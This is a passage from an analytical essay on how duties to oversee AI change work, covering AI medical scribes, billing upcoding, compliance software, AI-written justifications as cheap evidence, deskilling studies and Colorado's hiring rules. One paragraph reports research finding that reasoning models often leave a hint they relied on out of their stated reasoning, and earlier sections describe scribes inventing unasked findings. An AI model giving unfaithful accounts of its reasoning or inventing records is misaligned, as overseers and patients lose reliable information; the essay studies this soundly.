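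At an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 45% of 40-sentence notes would contain at least one invention if errors fell independently. A current product should do better, because the researchers tried many instructions for the AI, including some that worked badly, and better models have appeared since. But even a low error rate per sentence adds up over a whole note, so somebody still has to read all of it rather than glance at a few lines.

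Clinicians in the Los Angeles trial said they "occasionally" noticed clinically significant inaccuracies, which doesn't count any they missed. In a smaller study of 46 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's health system (Duggan and colleagues, 2025), participants spent about a fifth less time on notes per appointment, but some complained about how much editing and proofreading the drafts needed.

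The amount of editing is an unreliable measure of how carefully clinicians check drafts, because an unedited draft may have been perfect or may not have been read. As drafts improve, careful and careless clinicians will both make fewer changes, and the edit history will become less useful for telling them apart.

Other users of AI seem to check less when the result looks finished. Anthropic analysed almost 10,000 conversations with Claude for its AI Fluency Index, according to the technology news site The Decoder. When a conversation produced a document or a small app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. These differences are small, and users may check a document later, outside the chat. But the results are still a reason for concern about scribes, because every draft note looks finished.

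Checking an unfamiliar claim also takes more effort than writing a familiar one. A doctor who types "no weight loss" knows whether the patient was asked, but one who reads it in a draft at the end of a busy clinic has to remember, and may have seen 20 patients since.

### More diagnoses and higher bills

Scribes can also change what a visit costs. Under the 2021 billing rules, the level of an office visit can depend on how many problems the doctor dealt with. A visit to renew a prescription for stable high blood pressure would normally support level 3. If the doctor also manages the patient's stable diabetes, the visit becomes level 4.

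A tired doctor who writes the note in the evening may forget to mention the patient's diabetes and bill for a level 3 visit. An AI scribe that recorded the conversation will probably include the diabetes, which can raise the bill. The higher bill is correct if the doctor reviewed the patient's blood sugar and decided to leave the treatment alone. But if the doctor only asked "And the diabetes?" and the patient replied "Fine", a draft that lists diabetes among the problems managed would lead to a charge for care the doctor didn't provide.

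Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) collected early figures in *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race*. At Riverside Health in Virginia, billable work per doctor rose 11% after doctors began using an AI scribe, and they recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that raise payments to private Medicare plans. At Texas Oncology, the average number of diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1.

Health systems can reasonably say they are now recording care that doctors used to give without charging, while insurers can reasonably suspect that coding intensity has risen and the care has stayed the same. Both may be true at the same clinic. The figures come from before-and-after comparisons, and the 11% could include extra visits as well as higher bills per visit. Like Geruso and Layton's estimates for private Medicare plans, they cannot show whether the old codes were too low or the new ones are too high.

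At 2019 Medicare rates, a doctor with 3,000 visits a year who moved 5% of them from level 3 to level 4 would bring in about $5,250 more. Dai and colleagues expect insurers to respond with software of their own that marks claims down. Clinics would then have a reason to defend their claims with even more detailed notes, which would take almost no typing to produce.

The same could happen outside medicine wherever a record is worth money to the organisation that keeps it. For example, evidence of independent review is worth money to employers in Colorado.

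### Software that does the compliance work

AI can also help organisations comply with the rules on AI. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding where an organisation falls short of the EU's AI Act. Compliance officers often send engineers a questionnaire about topics such as accuracy, logging and human oversight. Someone then has to work out what the answers imply and what to do about them.

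The system does this in two stages. In the first, it looks for phrases that signal a particular gap. If the engineers write that they keep logs for three months, a simple rule compares this with the Act's six-month minimum and reports a problem. A language model handles ambiguous answers and explains each finding in a sentence. It then reads all the answers together and removes any finding that another answer clearly contradicts. In the second stage, the system ranks remedies from a catalogue and drafts a plan that links each remedy to the answer and the article of the law behind it.

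Driouich and colleagues tested it on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. It achieved an F1 score of 0.831, compared with 0.533 for the best alternative. A score of 1 would mean that it found every gap and raised no false alarms. It was perfect on log retention, where the task is to compare two numbers. The test was small, but it suggests that software could take over much of the tedious sorting.

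The system checks what people wrote about an AI product, not the product itself. If an answer contains words indicating that a control is in place, the software normally doesn't pursue it further, unless the accompanying notes contain a word such as "partially" or "roadmap", suggesting the control is incomplete. An engineer who writes confidently that staff can stop the product at any time will therefore pass, whether or not the stop button works. The researchers note that some gaps in robustness and oversight appear only when someone tests a working system.

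Now suppose the engineer asks another AI to fill in the questionnaire. It could write fluent answers that use all the right words. The file would be complete and would link each answer to the law, but perhaps no one would have pressed the button.

Commercial products such as Vanta and Drata avoid some of this by connecting directly to a company's computer systems. To check whether employees need a second login step, the software looks up the setting and records it with the date, which is much better evidence than someone's answer to a question. This works only for facts that a computer stores, so it can't show whether a recruiter thought about a candidate.

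### What does a free record prove?

An auditor who was not present when someone did the work has to infer it from the record. The inference relies on the record being harder to produce for someone who skipped the work. The economist Michael Spence made the general point in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), with education as the example. A signal separates two groups if it is worth the cost for one and not for the other. If a convincing record earns a reward R, costs an honest reviewer h and costs a dishonest one d, only the honest reviewer will produce it when

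h < R < d

A manager who has read a candidate's file can explain the decision in three minutes, but one who hasn't would have to read the file to invent a good explanation, and so might as well do the review. If AI can write the explanation from the file in seconds, the times these two managers need to produce one, h and d, both fall to almost nothing, and every manager will have an explanation whether or not they read the file.

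Suppose that 80 of 100 hiring managers really review their candidates, that 70 of those 80 write a detailed explanation, and that 5 of the other 20 make one up. An auditor who reads a detailed explanation can be about 93% confident that a review took place, since 70 of the 75 explanations come from managers who did one. Once software writes a detailed explanation for all 100 managers, the auditor's confidence falls to 80%, the same as if the auditor had read no explanation.

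In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, a website where programmers bid for work. Before language models were common, employers favoured applicants who tailored their letters to the job, and those applicants tended to be better at completing it. After AI made tailored letters easy to write, this connection largely disappeared. In their model of a market without this signal, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

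Help with writing does not always have this effect. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers in which correcting the spelling and grammar of CVs led to 8% more hires. Employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired, because clearer writing let them see the applicants' actual abilities. But the jobseekers had written the CVs themselves, and the software only corrected them. An AI that also supplies the reasons is closer to the case of the cover letters.

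Medical records had much of this problem before AI, because templates could already fill in normal findings that nobody had checked. Until recently, though, a paragraph that weighed two diagnoses against each other was fairly good evidence that someone had weighed them, but AI can now write that reasoning too.

Records are also useful for the information they contain. If a note correctly states that the doctor stopped a blood-pressure drug, it helps the next doctor no matter who wrote it. The argument applies only to the record's value as proof of effort, which Colorado's rebuttal evidence and many audits depend on.

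### Are machine logs better evidence?

The obvious reply is that auditors should use the logs that machines keep automatically instead of written explanations. These logs are more complete than anything a person would write, and the person who did the work usually cannot edit them.

For some questions this is right. Berdahl and colleagues needed trained observers to compare 180 emergency visits with their notes. A clinic with an ambient scribe already has a transcript of each visit, so it could check thousands of notes for recorded questions that nobody asked. The same check would catch the invented prostate examination. This might make American clinical notes more accurate than they have been for decades.

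A transcript also has gaps, because it records only what people said. A doctor can look at a throat in silence, just as a nurse in Copenhagen could check a monitor without announcing it. Clinics often delete the recordings soon afterward to protect patients' privacy, and they may also prefer not to keep evidence that could contradict the note in court. If doctors learn that auditors use the transcripts, some will start to recite findings for the microphone. A recited finding is easier to check than a template because the patient hears it too, but reciting it takes time during the visit.

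People can also fake activity in an automatic log. In 2024, Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees after reviewing allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to look as if they were working. A reviewer who knows that the system counts minutes can leave a file open without reading it. It is harder to fake several records so that they agree, such as the time spent in the file, the pages opened and the changes made.

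A log entry showing that an agent opened a file at 10:42 records an event, but the agent's explanation of why it did so is more text from the model and may be wrong. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations at Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They slipped hints into test questions and looked at cases in which a model had used the hint to reach its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are old by now and newer ones may do better, but an auditor should still keep such explanations separate from the event logs, which are more reliable.

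More complete logs also bring back the problem of volume. An auditor who receives 6.4 million words a week for each engineer will need AI to search them, and somebody will then have to check the AI's search.

Machines can take over most record-keeping, such as logging which version of a tool ran, when it ran, what it produced and who opened the result. People would still have to supply what a machine could not have produced without them. A recruiter might phone a former employer and learn something that is not in the file, or a doctor might notice that a patient's account of a cough does not match the spouse's. A judgment that someone enters before seeing the AI's output also keeps some value as evidence, provided that they have not consulted another AI.

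An auditor can also pick three of last week's candidates and ask the manager to talk about them. A manager who read the files can do this without preparation, while one who did not will have trouble, however good the paperwork is. The conversation takes perhaps 15 minutes and adds nothing to the other candidates' files. It has to happen soon after the review, before an honest manager forgets, and the auditor has to know enough about the job to recognise a good answer.

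## Does overseeing AI erode tacit judgment?

An auditor who asks a manager about last week's job candidates will learn little unless both of them still know how to judge a candidate. That skill could erode in three ways. People may get less practice because the AI does the task. Having to justify their decisions may change how they think. And employers may hire fewer beginners, so fewer people learn the work. Only the need to justify decisions comes directly from oversight requirements.

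### Less practice for doctors

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. Doctors then used AI for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the tool with those done without it in the three months after.

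In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI tool was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

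The doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. The Hospitalist reports that patients with an adenoma averaged 0.22 advanced ones before the change and 0.28 after. That works out at about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. Doctors found cancer in 6 of 795 patients before and 8 of 648 after, too few to show a trend.

The tool may not have caused the drop. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Detection fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts, which suggests local conditions mattered too.

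Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 2,000 procedures. A change of habit seems more likely. A doctor who is used to seeing a marker on the screen might search less actively on a day without one, and might recover after a few weeks. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to find out.

Other evidence from colonoscopy is more encouraging. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a "reassuring signal" about this kind of AI. Doctors who look closely at what the tool marks could learn to recognise growths they used to miss.

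### Less practice for programmers

The Polish doctors already had the skill. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes a different problem, in which beginners never become good at the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

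The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower, out of 27, and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the ability to find faults in code. Programmers without AI had encountered more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. This is a concern for oversight because finding faults in AI-written code is much of what an overseer does.

Results varied widely within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants by how they used the assistant.

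| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
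| Repeatedly asked it to find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The two people in the top-scoring group did roughly what a conscientious overseer would do, and the four in the bottom group had handed the checking to the AI. But these groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the better scorers may simply have been more curious. The top group's code would also be hard to tell from the code of those who delegated everything, since the AI wrote both.

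The experiment lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, because people who use them don't have to think about what to ask at each step. They did not test whether the AI group would have caught up after a week of working with Trio.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) found something similar in an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than other students on mathematics practice problems, but 17% worse on an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also reports that, across a number of controlled experiments, AI improved performance while people used it but left their later unaided performance unchanged or lower, depending heavily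 on the tool's design. It does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale, because the experiments that measure learning are small and the usage data from millions of people doesn't record what they learned.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) comes closer to that scale by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't enforce a ban on AI, but the major international contests ban it and supervise entrants in person. The pattern of who qualified for those contests is consistent with AI helping people who practise alongside it and holding back people who use it instead of practising. However, Codeforces users choose how to practise, so people in the first group may be more determined.

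These studies are about using AI rather than overseeing it. Nobody required the Polish doctors to justify their decisions about the AI's markers, or the programmers to log what they had checked. The same loss could occur at a company with no oversight requirements. A duty to check might reduce the loss if it makes people work through the problem, as the two best programmers did.

### Having to give reasons

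Psychologists have been testing the effects of justification for decades, mostly by giving students small tasks. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. All the students rated the jams, but some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The average correlation with the trained tasters' ranking was 0.55 for students who had not given reasons and 0.11 for those who had. An experiment on choosing college courses had a similar result.

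Wilson and Schooler proposed that people give reasons that are easy to put into words, such as how lumpy the jam is, and then adjust their opinion to fit. The danger is that a paediatrician who spends years writing "colour, stillness, eye contact" to explain why one child should go first could start to judge by those three things. But the students tasting jam had no expertise to lose, and the researchers measured one opinion straight after one list of reasons, so they did not show that anyone's taste got worse.

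Later research used faces, which were Polanyi's own example. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990 that people who watched a video of a robbery and then described the robber's face in words were worse at picking it out of a line-up. In 2014, dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment and confirmed the effect, but its size depended heavily on timing. When people wrote the description shortly before the line-up, correct identifications fell by about 16 percentage points. When they wrote it straight after the video and waited 20 minutes, correct identifications fell by only about 4 points.

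Having to explain their judgments may harm experts less than people who are still learning. Melcher and Schooler (1996) asked people to taste a wine and recognise it later. Describing the wine harmed recognition among regular drinkers without training, but not among novices or trained experts. One explanation is that regular drinkers could taste more than they could describe, whereas experts had the words for what they tasted. By analogy, a doctor midway through training might lose more by explaining each judgment than a consultant would. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI.

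A hiring manager also has to justify decisions to somebody. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments on this and finds that expecting to justify a decision makes people think harder and more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. People must know about the duty before they form an opinion, and they must not know what the audience wants to hear. The audience must care about accuracy, take more interest in how people reached the decision than in what they decided, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

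People who have to justify a decision tend to move towards their audience's view if they know it, and to defend what they did if they learn only afterwards that they must justify it. The old American billing rules did badly by this standard, because doctors knew exactly which items the auditor wanted to see. Colorado's new rules do better, because managers know in advance that they may have to show their reasoning, and the state has a legitimate interest in it. But because the rules count a departure from the AI's output in the manager's favour, Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that some managers will lean towards disagreeing with the AI.

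More thinking can also make a decision worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked people to predict a student's grades from a useful fact, such as weekly hours of study, and sometimes added irrelevant details about the student. The irrelevant details made predictions less extreme, especially among people who expected to justify their predictions, because they tried to use all the information they had. A reviewer who has to account for all the material on a candidate could make the same mistake.

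### Judging the process or the result

Organisations can ask people to justify how they made a decision or hold them responsible for the outcome. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that people judged better when they had to explain their process, and that responsibility for outcomes alone could make their judgments less consistent. Most AI oversight rules also focus on process, requiring people to explain what they looked at and why.

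The advantage of having to explain one's process depends on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) had people learn to predict an outcome from several cues. In the simpler tasks, each cue added a fixed amount to the answer, as when a flat's rent depends on its floor area and its distance from the centre. People who had to explain their process did better on these than people held responsible for their results. In the harder tasks, the meaning of one cue depended on the others, and the advantage disappeared.

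According to the researchers, having to explain a process helps people work out rules about separate cues but doesn't improve their ability to compare a case with similar ones they remember. The paediatrician's tacit judgment depends on that kind of comparison, because stillness is normal in a sleeping toddler and worrying in one who is awake and feverish. Explaining the process didn't improve such judgments in these experiments, but it didn't damage them either, so the experiments don't show that it erodes tacit judgment.

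People can learn better from results when they see them often enough. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those held accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their process, and the gap grew over time. Those held accountable for their process were better at sharing knowledge that helped others forecast. Combining the two kinds of accountability kept some of both advantages.

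Forecasters find out whether they were right, but a hiring manager never learns how a rejected candidate would have done, and a doctor who sends a patient home may not hear about a missed diagnosis. Where results are hard to see, a rule based on the process may be the only practical one, even if people learn less from it.

### Fewer people learning the trade

Juniors fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in 2025 to 9% in mid-2026, and from 21% of its technical staff to 14%, according to Token Runner. About a third of the company's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers reported hiring less because of AI. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers also gave autonomy and judgment more weight relative to technical expertise than before. People usually acquire such judgment in junior jobs, which the company now fills less often.

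These shares make the change look larger than it was, because the company tripled in size in a year and technical staff went from 61% of the total to 56%. If it is three times the size it was in early 2025, it now has about 1.8 times as many junior technical staff. There are also about six experienced colleagues for each junior, up from about four, so juniors at Anthropic could in principle get more guidance than before. The problem would be much worse at a company that changed its hiring in the same way without growing.

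It is too early to say whether the wider economy is following. In a March 2026 working paper described by TechInformed, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI. They found tentative evidence that hiring into those occupations had slowed for people aged 22 to 25, but higher interest rates or earlier over-hiring could also have made companies cautious about beginners.

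Experienced staff worry about their own skills too. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. Some described what the company calls the "paradox of supervision": people need coding skills to supervise Claude, and may lose those skills by relying on it. One engineer worried less about losing the ability to work without AI than about losing the ability to use it safely. Another said that debugging a hard problem by hand used to involve reading a lot of code that turned out not to matter, and that engineers came to understand the system through this reading.

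The security engineer who rejected one of Claude's proposals described it as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior might suggest. Only an experienced person would have had the understanding to see the danger.

Others at the company disagreed. One admitted losing skills but expected to be able to recover them, and another doubted that programmers would ever need to work the old way again. Some deliberately practised without Claude to maintain their skills. Juniors brought fewer questions to senior colleagues, but one senior engineer thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. Employees gave these views to their own employer under their own names, and the models they used are now well out of date. The interviews show what people worried about but don't show whether their skills had declined.

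Working with AI can also make tacit knowledge explicit. Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. Developers described learning new skills with AI and writing down what they knew as context and standards to guide it. A new colleague could read those instructions, but the instructions would still leave out whatever the developer could not put into words.

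The managers said they were hiring less because of AI, and none of this evidence shows that oversight requirements caused the loss of junior jobs. But such requirements could reduce junior hiring, because a law that requires reviewers with expertise and authority gives employers a reason to hire experienced people. Or checking AI output could become a good first job, if beginners do it alongside someone who can explain what they missed.

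### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

Colorado considered rewarding people for recording their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. Requiring this might preserve their skill, because they would practice on every case and could learn from those where their answer differs from the AI's.

The most relevant test had discouraging results. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) describes three experiments that measured whether people learned anything while making nutrition choices with simulated AI advice.

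| What participants saw | Better decisions with AI? | Did they learn? |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and an explanation before choosing | Yes | No |
| A recommendation and an explanation after making their own choice | Yes | No |
| An explanation without a recommendation | Yes | Yes |

Choosing before seeing the AI's answer did not help people learn. Perhaps they checked whether the AI agreed and skipped the explanation. People who received only an explanation had to use it to reach an answer. This result resembles the Turkish students' experience with hints, and suggests that withholding the AI's answer may help learning more than delaying it. However, the participants were not experts, and a design that fails to teach novices a new skill could still keep experts using a skill they already have.

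Other experiments measured decisions rather than learning. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think before accepting AI advice, including having them make their own decision first. Together, the three designs led people to accept wrong advice less often than simply showing them an explanation did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

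Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer did not lengthen the task. It made the radiologists rely less on the AI without making them better at judging when it was right, possibly because people find it hard to abandon an answer once they have written it down.

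That stubbornness does more harm as AI becomes more capable. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to diagnose written cases with an AI system that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. Both groups with AI did clearly better than those without it, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant, so recording a judgment first reduced accuracy little or not at all. The study did not test the clinicians later without the system.

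Software designers have started to build tools that require people to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes one for evaluating documents such as grant proposals. After reviewers finish their own assessment, the tool shows it next to the AI's, highlights the differences and gives the evidence for each of the AI's conclusions. Reviewers can mark where they think the AI went wrong. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a simulated review of one academic paper and did not measure whether it helps reviewers keep their skills.

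A busy reviewer can defeat any such design by typing "average" in every box to unlock the AI's answer. Whether reviewers make a real attempt probably depends on whether anyone looks at their first judgments and whether mistakes lead to help or a lower performance rating.

### Has anyone tested the duty itself?

None of the studies here isolated the effect of an oversight duty on skill. That would require giving two groups the same AI and the same cases, making only one group check, log or justify its decisions, and later testing both without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues compared doctors before and after AI arrived, and Shen and Tamkin compared programmers with and without it. The jam and forecasting experiments varied what people had to justify, but did not involve AI.

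Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong advice or missed a problem. Students who were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid than students with no such responsibility. Making students responsible only for other parts of the task, such as responding quickly, did not reduce these errors. Holding people responsible for accuracy can therefore make them check automation more carefully, at least during an experiment. The students were not tested later without the aid, so it is unknown whether the extra checking improved or preserved their own skill.

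Official records are unlikely to fill the gap. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in the Canadian government's public register of AI systems and found that the register describes the technology but systematically omits the discretion and training of the people who operate it.

An employer could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. A company with 40 recruiters could give them all the same AI tool and have 20, chosen at random, write a short justification for each decision. All 40 would assess the same set of past applications without AI before the trial and again six months later. A third group could record its own rating before seeing the AI's score. The company could compare the recruiters' ratings with the work records of the applicants it hired, but it would have no such records for those it rejected.

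## How are AI oversight duties likely to change work by 2030?

Until somebody runs an experiment like that, medicine has the longest record of how documentation duties affect skilled workers. AI oversight differs from medical documentation in some ways that suggest smaller effects than doctors experienced, and in others that suggest larger ones.

### How far does the medical comparison carry over?

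AI records will probably grow less than clinical notes did, because employers have less to gain from them. An American doctor could once earn about $35 by adding three words to a note, while a Colorado recruiter isn't paid for writing one and an employer with poor records mainly risks a penalty. Employers can still benefit from good evidence of independent review, which can let them avoid explaining and reconsidering their rejections, so the difference is smaller than the payments suggest. Fear of a penalty can also produce long records. Recruiters have to show that they reviewed "substantial" information without knowing how much is enough, whereas doctors could work out when a note supported level 4 billing and stop there.

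AI systems log events automatically, so people should have less to write. The contrast with medicine is weaker than it seems, since by 2018 clinicians in Oregon were typing only 29% of the text in their notes. Automatic logs will record when people opened a file or which version of a tool they used, but people will still have to supply their reasons, or at least approve them.

People who oversee AI agents have much more material to check than doctors do. A doctor who sees 20 patients writes 20 notes, while an engineer at Anthropic would need 424 hours to read what AI agents write in a week. Doctors' experience is therefore little help in predicting how people will cope. The volume makes people more likely to read samples and leave the rest to other AI systems.

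AI can also draft the evidence that a person did the checking. Records can therefore get longer while people spend less time on them.

The best reason to expect smaller effects is that AI rules are new, and governments have delayed, narrowed or barely enforced them. By contrast, the E/M rules set fees for about 25 years, and payers could demand their money back. Colorado's duties will be three years old at the end of 2029, and Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, describes the new act as "decidedly narrower" than the one it replaced. If the EU keeps to its postponed dates, people who oversee AI in hiring and credit will have had 25 months of practice by then, and those who oversee it in medical devices will have had 17. Workplaces can adopt a new form in months, but the way people judge probably takes years to change, so delay and weak enforcement lower the forecast for lost skill more than the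 one for new paperwork.

On balance, medicine is a better guide to what the records will look like than to how long people will spend on them.

### A hiring team before and after Colorado's rule

Recruiters at a hypothetical logistics company in Denver fill 60 jobs a year. Each job attracts 100 applicants, and an AI tool ranks them all. In 2026, a recruiter opens only the 20 top-ranked applications for each job, spends five minutes on each and invites eight people to interview. The reviews take 100 hours a year, and the recruiters write down almost nothing.

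From January 2027, the company has to assume that the law covers its tool. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) told employers in August to expect the law to cover any tool that ranks or scores people. The company can probably defend its choice among the eight people it interviews, because the interviews take time and produce notes, but it has no defence for rejecting the 80 people it ruled out on their ranking alone.

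The recruiters could read every application. At three minutes to read each one and one minute to record the reasons, that would take 400 hours a year. If a recruiter's time costs $45 an hour, the extra 300 hours would cost $13,500.

The company could instead send explanations to the people it rejects and review the cases of those who ask. The 92 applicants per job who get no interview total 5,520 a year. If 3% of them ask and each review takes an hour, that adds 166 hours. Reading everything would take less time only if more than about 5% asked. Reviews may also delay hiring. The August draft required companies to suspend a rejection during the review where possible, and Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, warned that this could cause significant delays.

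Crenshaw also predicted that some small businesses would abandon AI tools or leave Colorado. Without a ranking, the Denver recruiters would have 100 unsorted applications per job and would probably use fixed requirements instead. The state's October draft gave employers another reason to use such requirements because, according to Crenshaw's later letter, it accepted consistently applied cut-offs as evidence against the presumption. A rule that every driver must hold a current licence takes seconds to apply and is easy to document, but it also rejects a driver with 20 years' experience whose licence expired last week.

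By 2029, the company will more likely have found a response that takes almost no extra time. For each applicant, its hiring software fills in a form stating that the recruiter considered the person's work history and qualifications, and suggests two sentences of reasons. The recruiter opens each of the 100 applications for a minute, occasionally changes a word, and clicks "confirm".

| Approach | Applications opened per job | Minutes on each | Written justifications per job | Hours a year |
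|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, before the rule | 20 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| Read everything | 100 | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Review on request | 20, plus about 3 on request | 5, or 60 on request | About 3 | 266 |
| Let software draft the forms | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The drafted forms would help some applicants, because a person would glance at the bottom 80 for the first time and might notice that the tool had misread a career break. But the top 20 would get a fifth of the attention they had before, while the company would have a much more impressive file on each of them. An investigator could find the one-minute visits in the software's log, and Colorado's list of evidence includes whether the reviewer had enough time. The company will worry about this only if it expects someone to ask for the log.

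The numbers in this example are invented, and published estimates don't help much in checking them. California estimated a first-year cost of $835 million for all affected businesses, but didn't show what a recruiter would do differently. In Colorado, anyone can request a cost-benefit analysis of proposed rules, but only within five days of their publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Crenshaw argued in the September letter that human review without AI help could become "extremely costly and slow" for large companies, but gave no figures.

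### Eight forecasts

The probabilities below are the author's judgment. They are uncertain, since even official predictions about paperwork can be wrong. CMS, for example, overestimated the time its 2021 reform would save doctors.

| Forecast | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, at least three of the ten most widely used American hiring systems include a standard form for recording independent review of an AI score. | 90% | Two or fewer of the ten offer one. |
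| By the end of 2029, a published audit, court file or study describes an organisation that sets a minimum override rate or rewards staff for overriding AI. | 50% | No such document appears. |
| By the end of 2029, records of human review are longer than in 2027 and people spend less time on each, in most workplaces that have published figures for both. | 70% | In at least half of these workplaces, records have not grown or the time spent on each has not fallen. |
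| By the end of 2028, most large American companies that use AI agents have another AI system check the bulk of the agents' output before a person sees it. | 80% | A representative survey finds that half or fewer do this. |
| By the end of 2029, at least half of workers who use several AI systems have the job of managing them in their job description or performance goals. | 65% | A survey comparable to the 2026 one described below finds a lower share. |
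| In 2029, people aged 22 to 25 make up a smaller share of new hires than in 2025 in the American occupations most exposed to AI. | 70% | Their share is the same or higher. |
| If a government repeals an oversight duty by the end of 2028, after organisations have followed it for at least a year, most of them still make the same records a year later. | 80% | Most have stopped or cut the records by more than half. |
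| By the end of 2029, a randomised trial finds that a duty to log, check or justify decisions reduced people's unaided skill, compared with people who used the same AI without the duty. | 10% | No trial finds this. |

If no government repeals an AI oversight duty in time, or no workplace publishes figures on record length and review time, the forecasts that depend on such evidence will remain untested.

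### Standard forms and override targets

The forecast about standard forms is the safest because every Colorado employer needs evidence on the same few points. A software company can write one form and sell it to thousands of customers, much as medical-record companies designed templates around the E/M rules. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) already advised organisations to build templates for notices and designate trained reviewers. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft also supplied sample wording, such as a notice to a rejected candidate that an automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores.

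Weak enforcement would hardly affect this forecast, since a form costs little to add and is easy to advertise. The forecast is more likely to be wrong if the court strikes down Colorado's law early in 2027 and software companies decide to wait.

Lawyers may also prefer that reviewers use stock phrases. Crenshaw warned that detailed records of each review could create "significant unnecessary exposure in future litigation". If a recruiter writes that a candidate "seemed tired and might not last", the rejected candidate could quote it in court. "Experience did not match the requirements" is safer, but a later reader would learn almost nothing from it about why the recruiter chose somebody else.

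It is harder to predict whether companies will set targets for overrides. Colorado accepts a departure from the AI's output as evidence that the reviewer was independent, and Crenshaw complained that the August draft even implied that a reviewer who upheld a decision had not really reviewed it. But an override helps an employer defend only that one decision, not the manager's other decisions, so the law gives companies less reason to collect overrides than it might seem.

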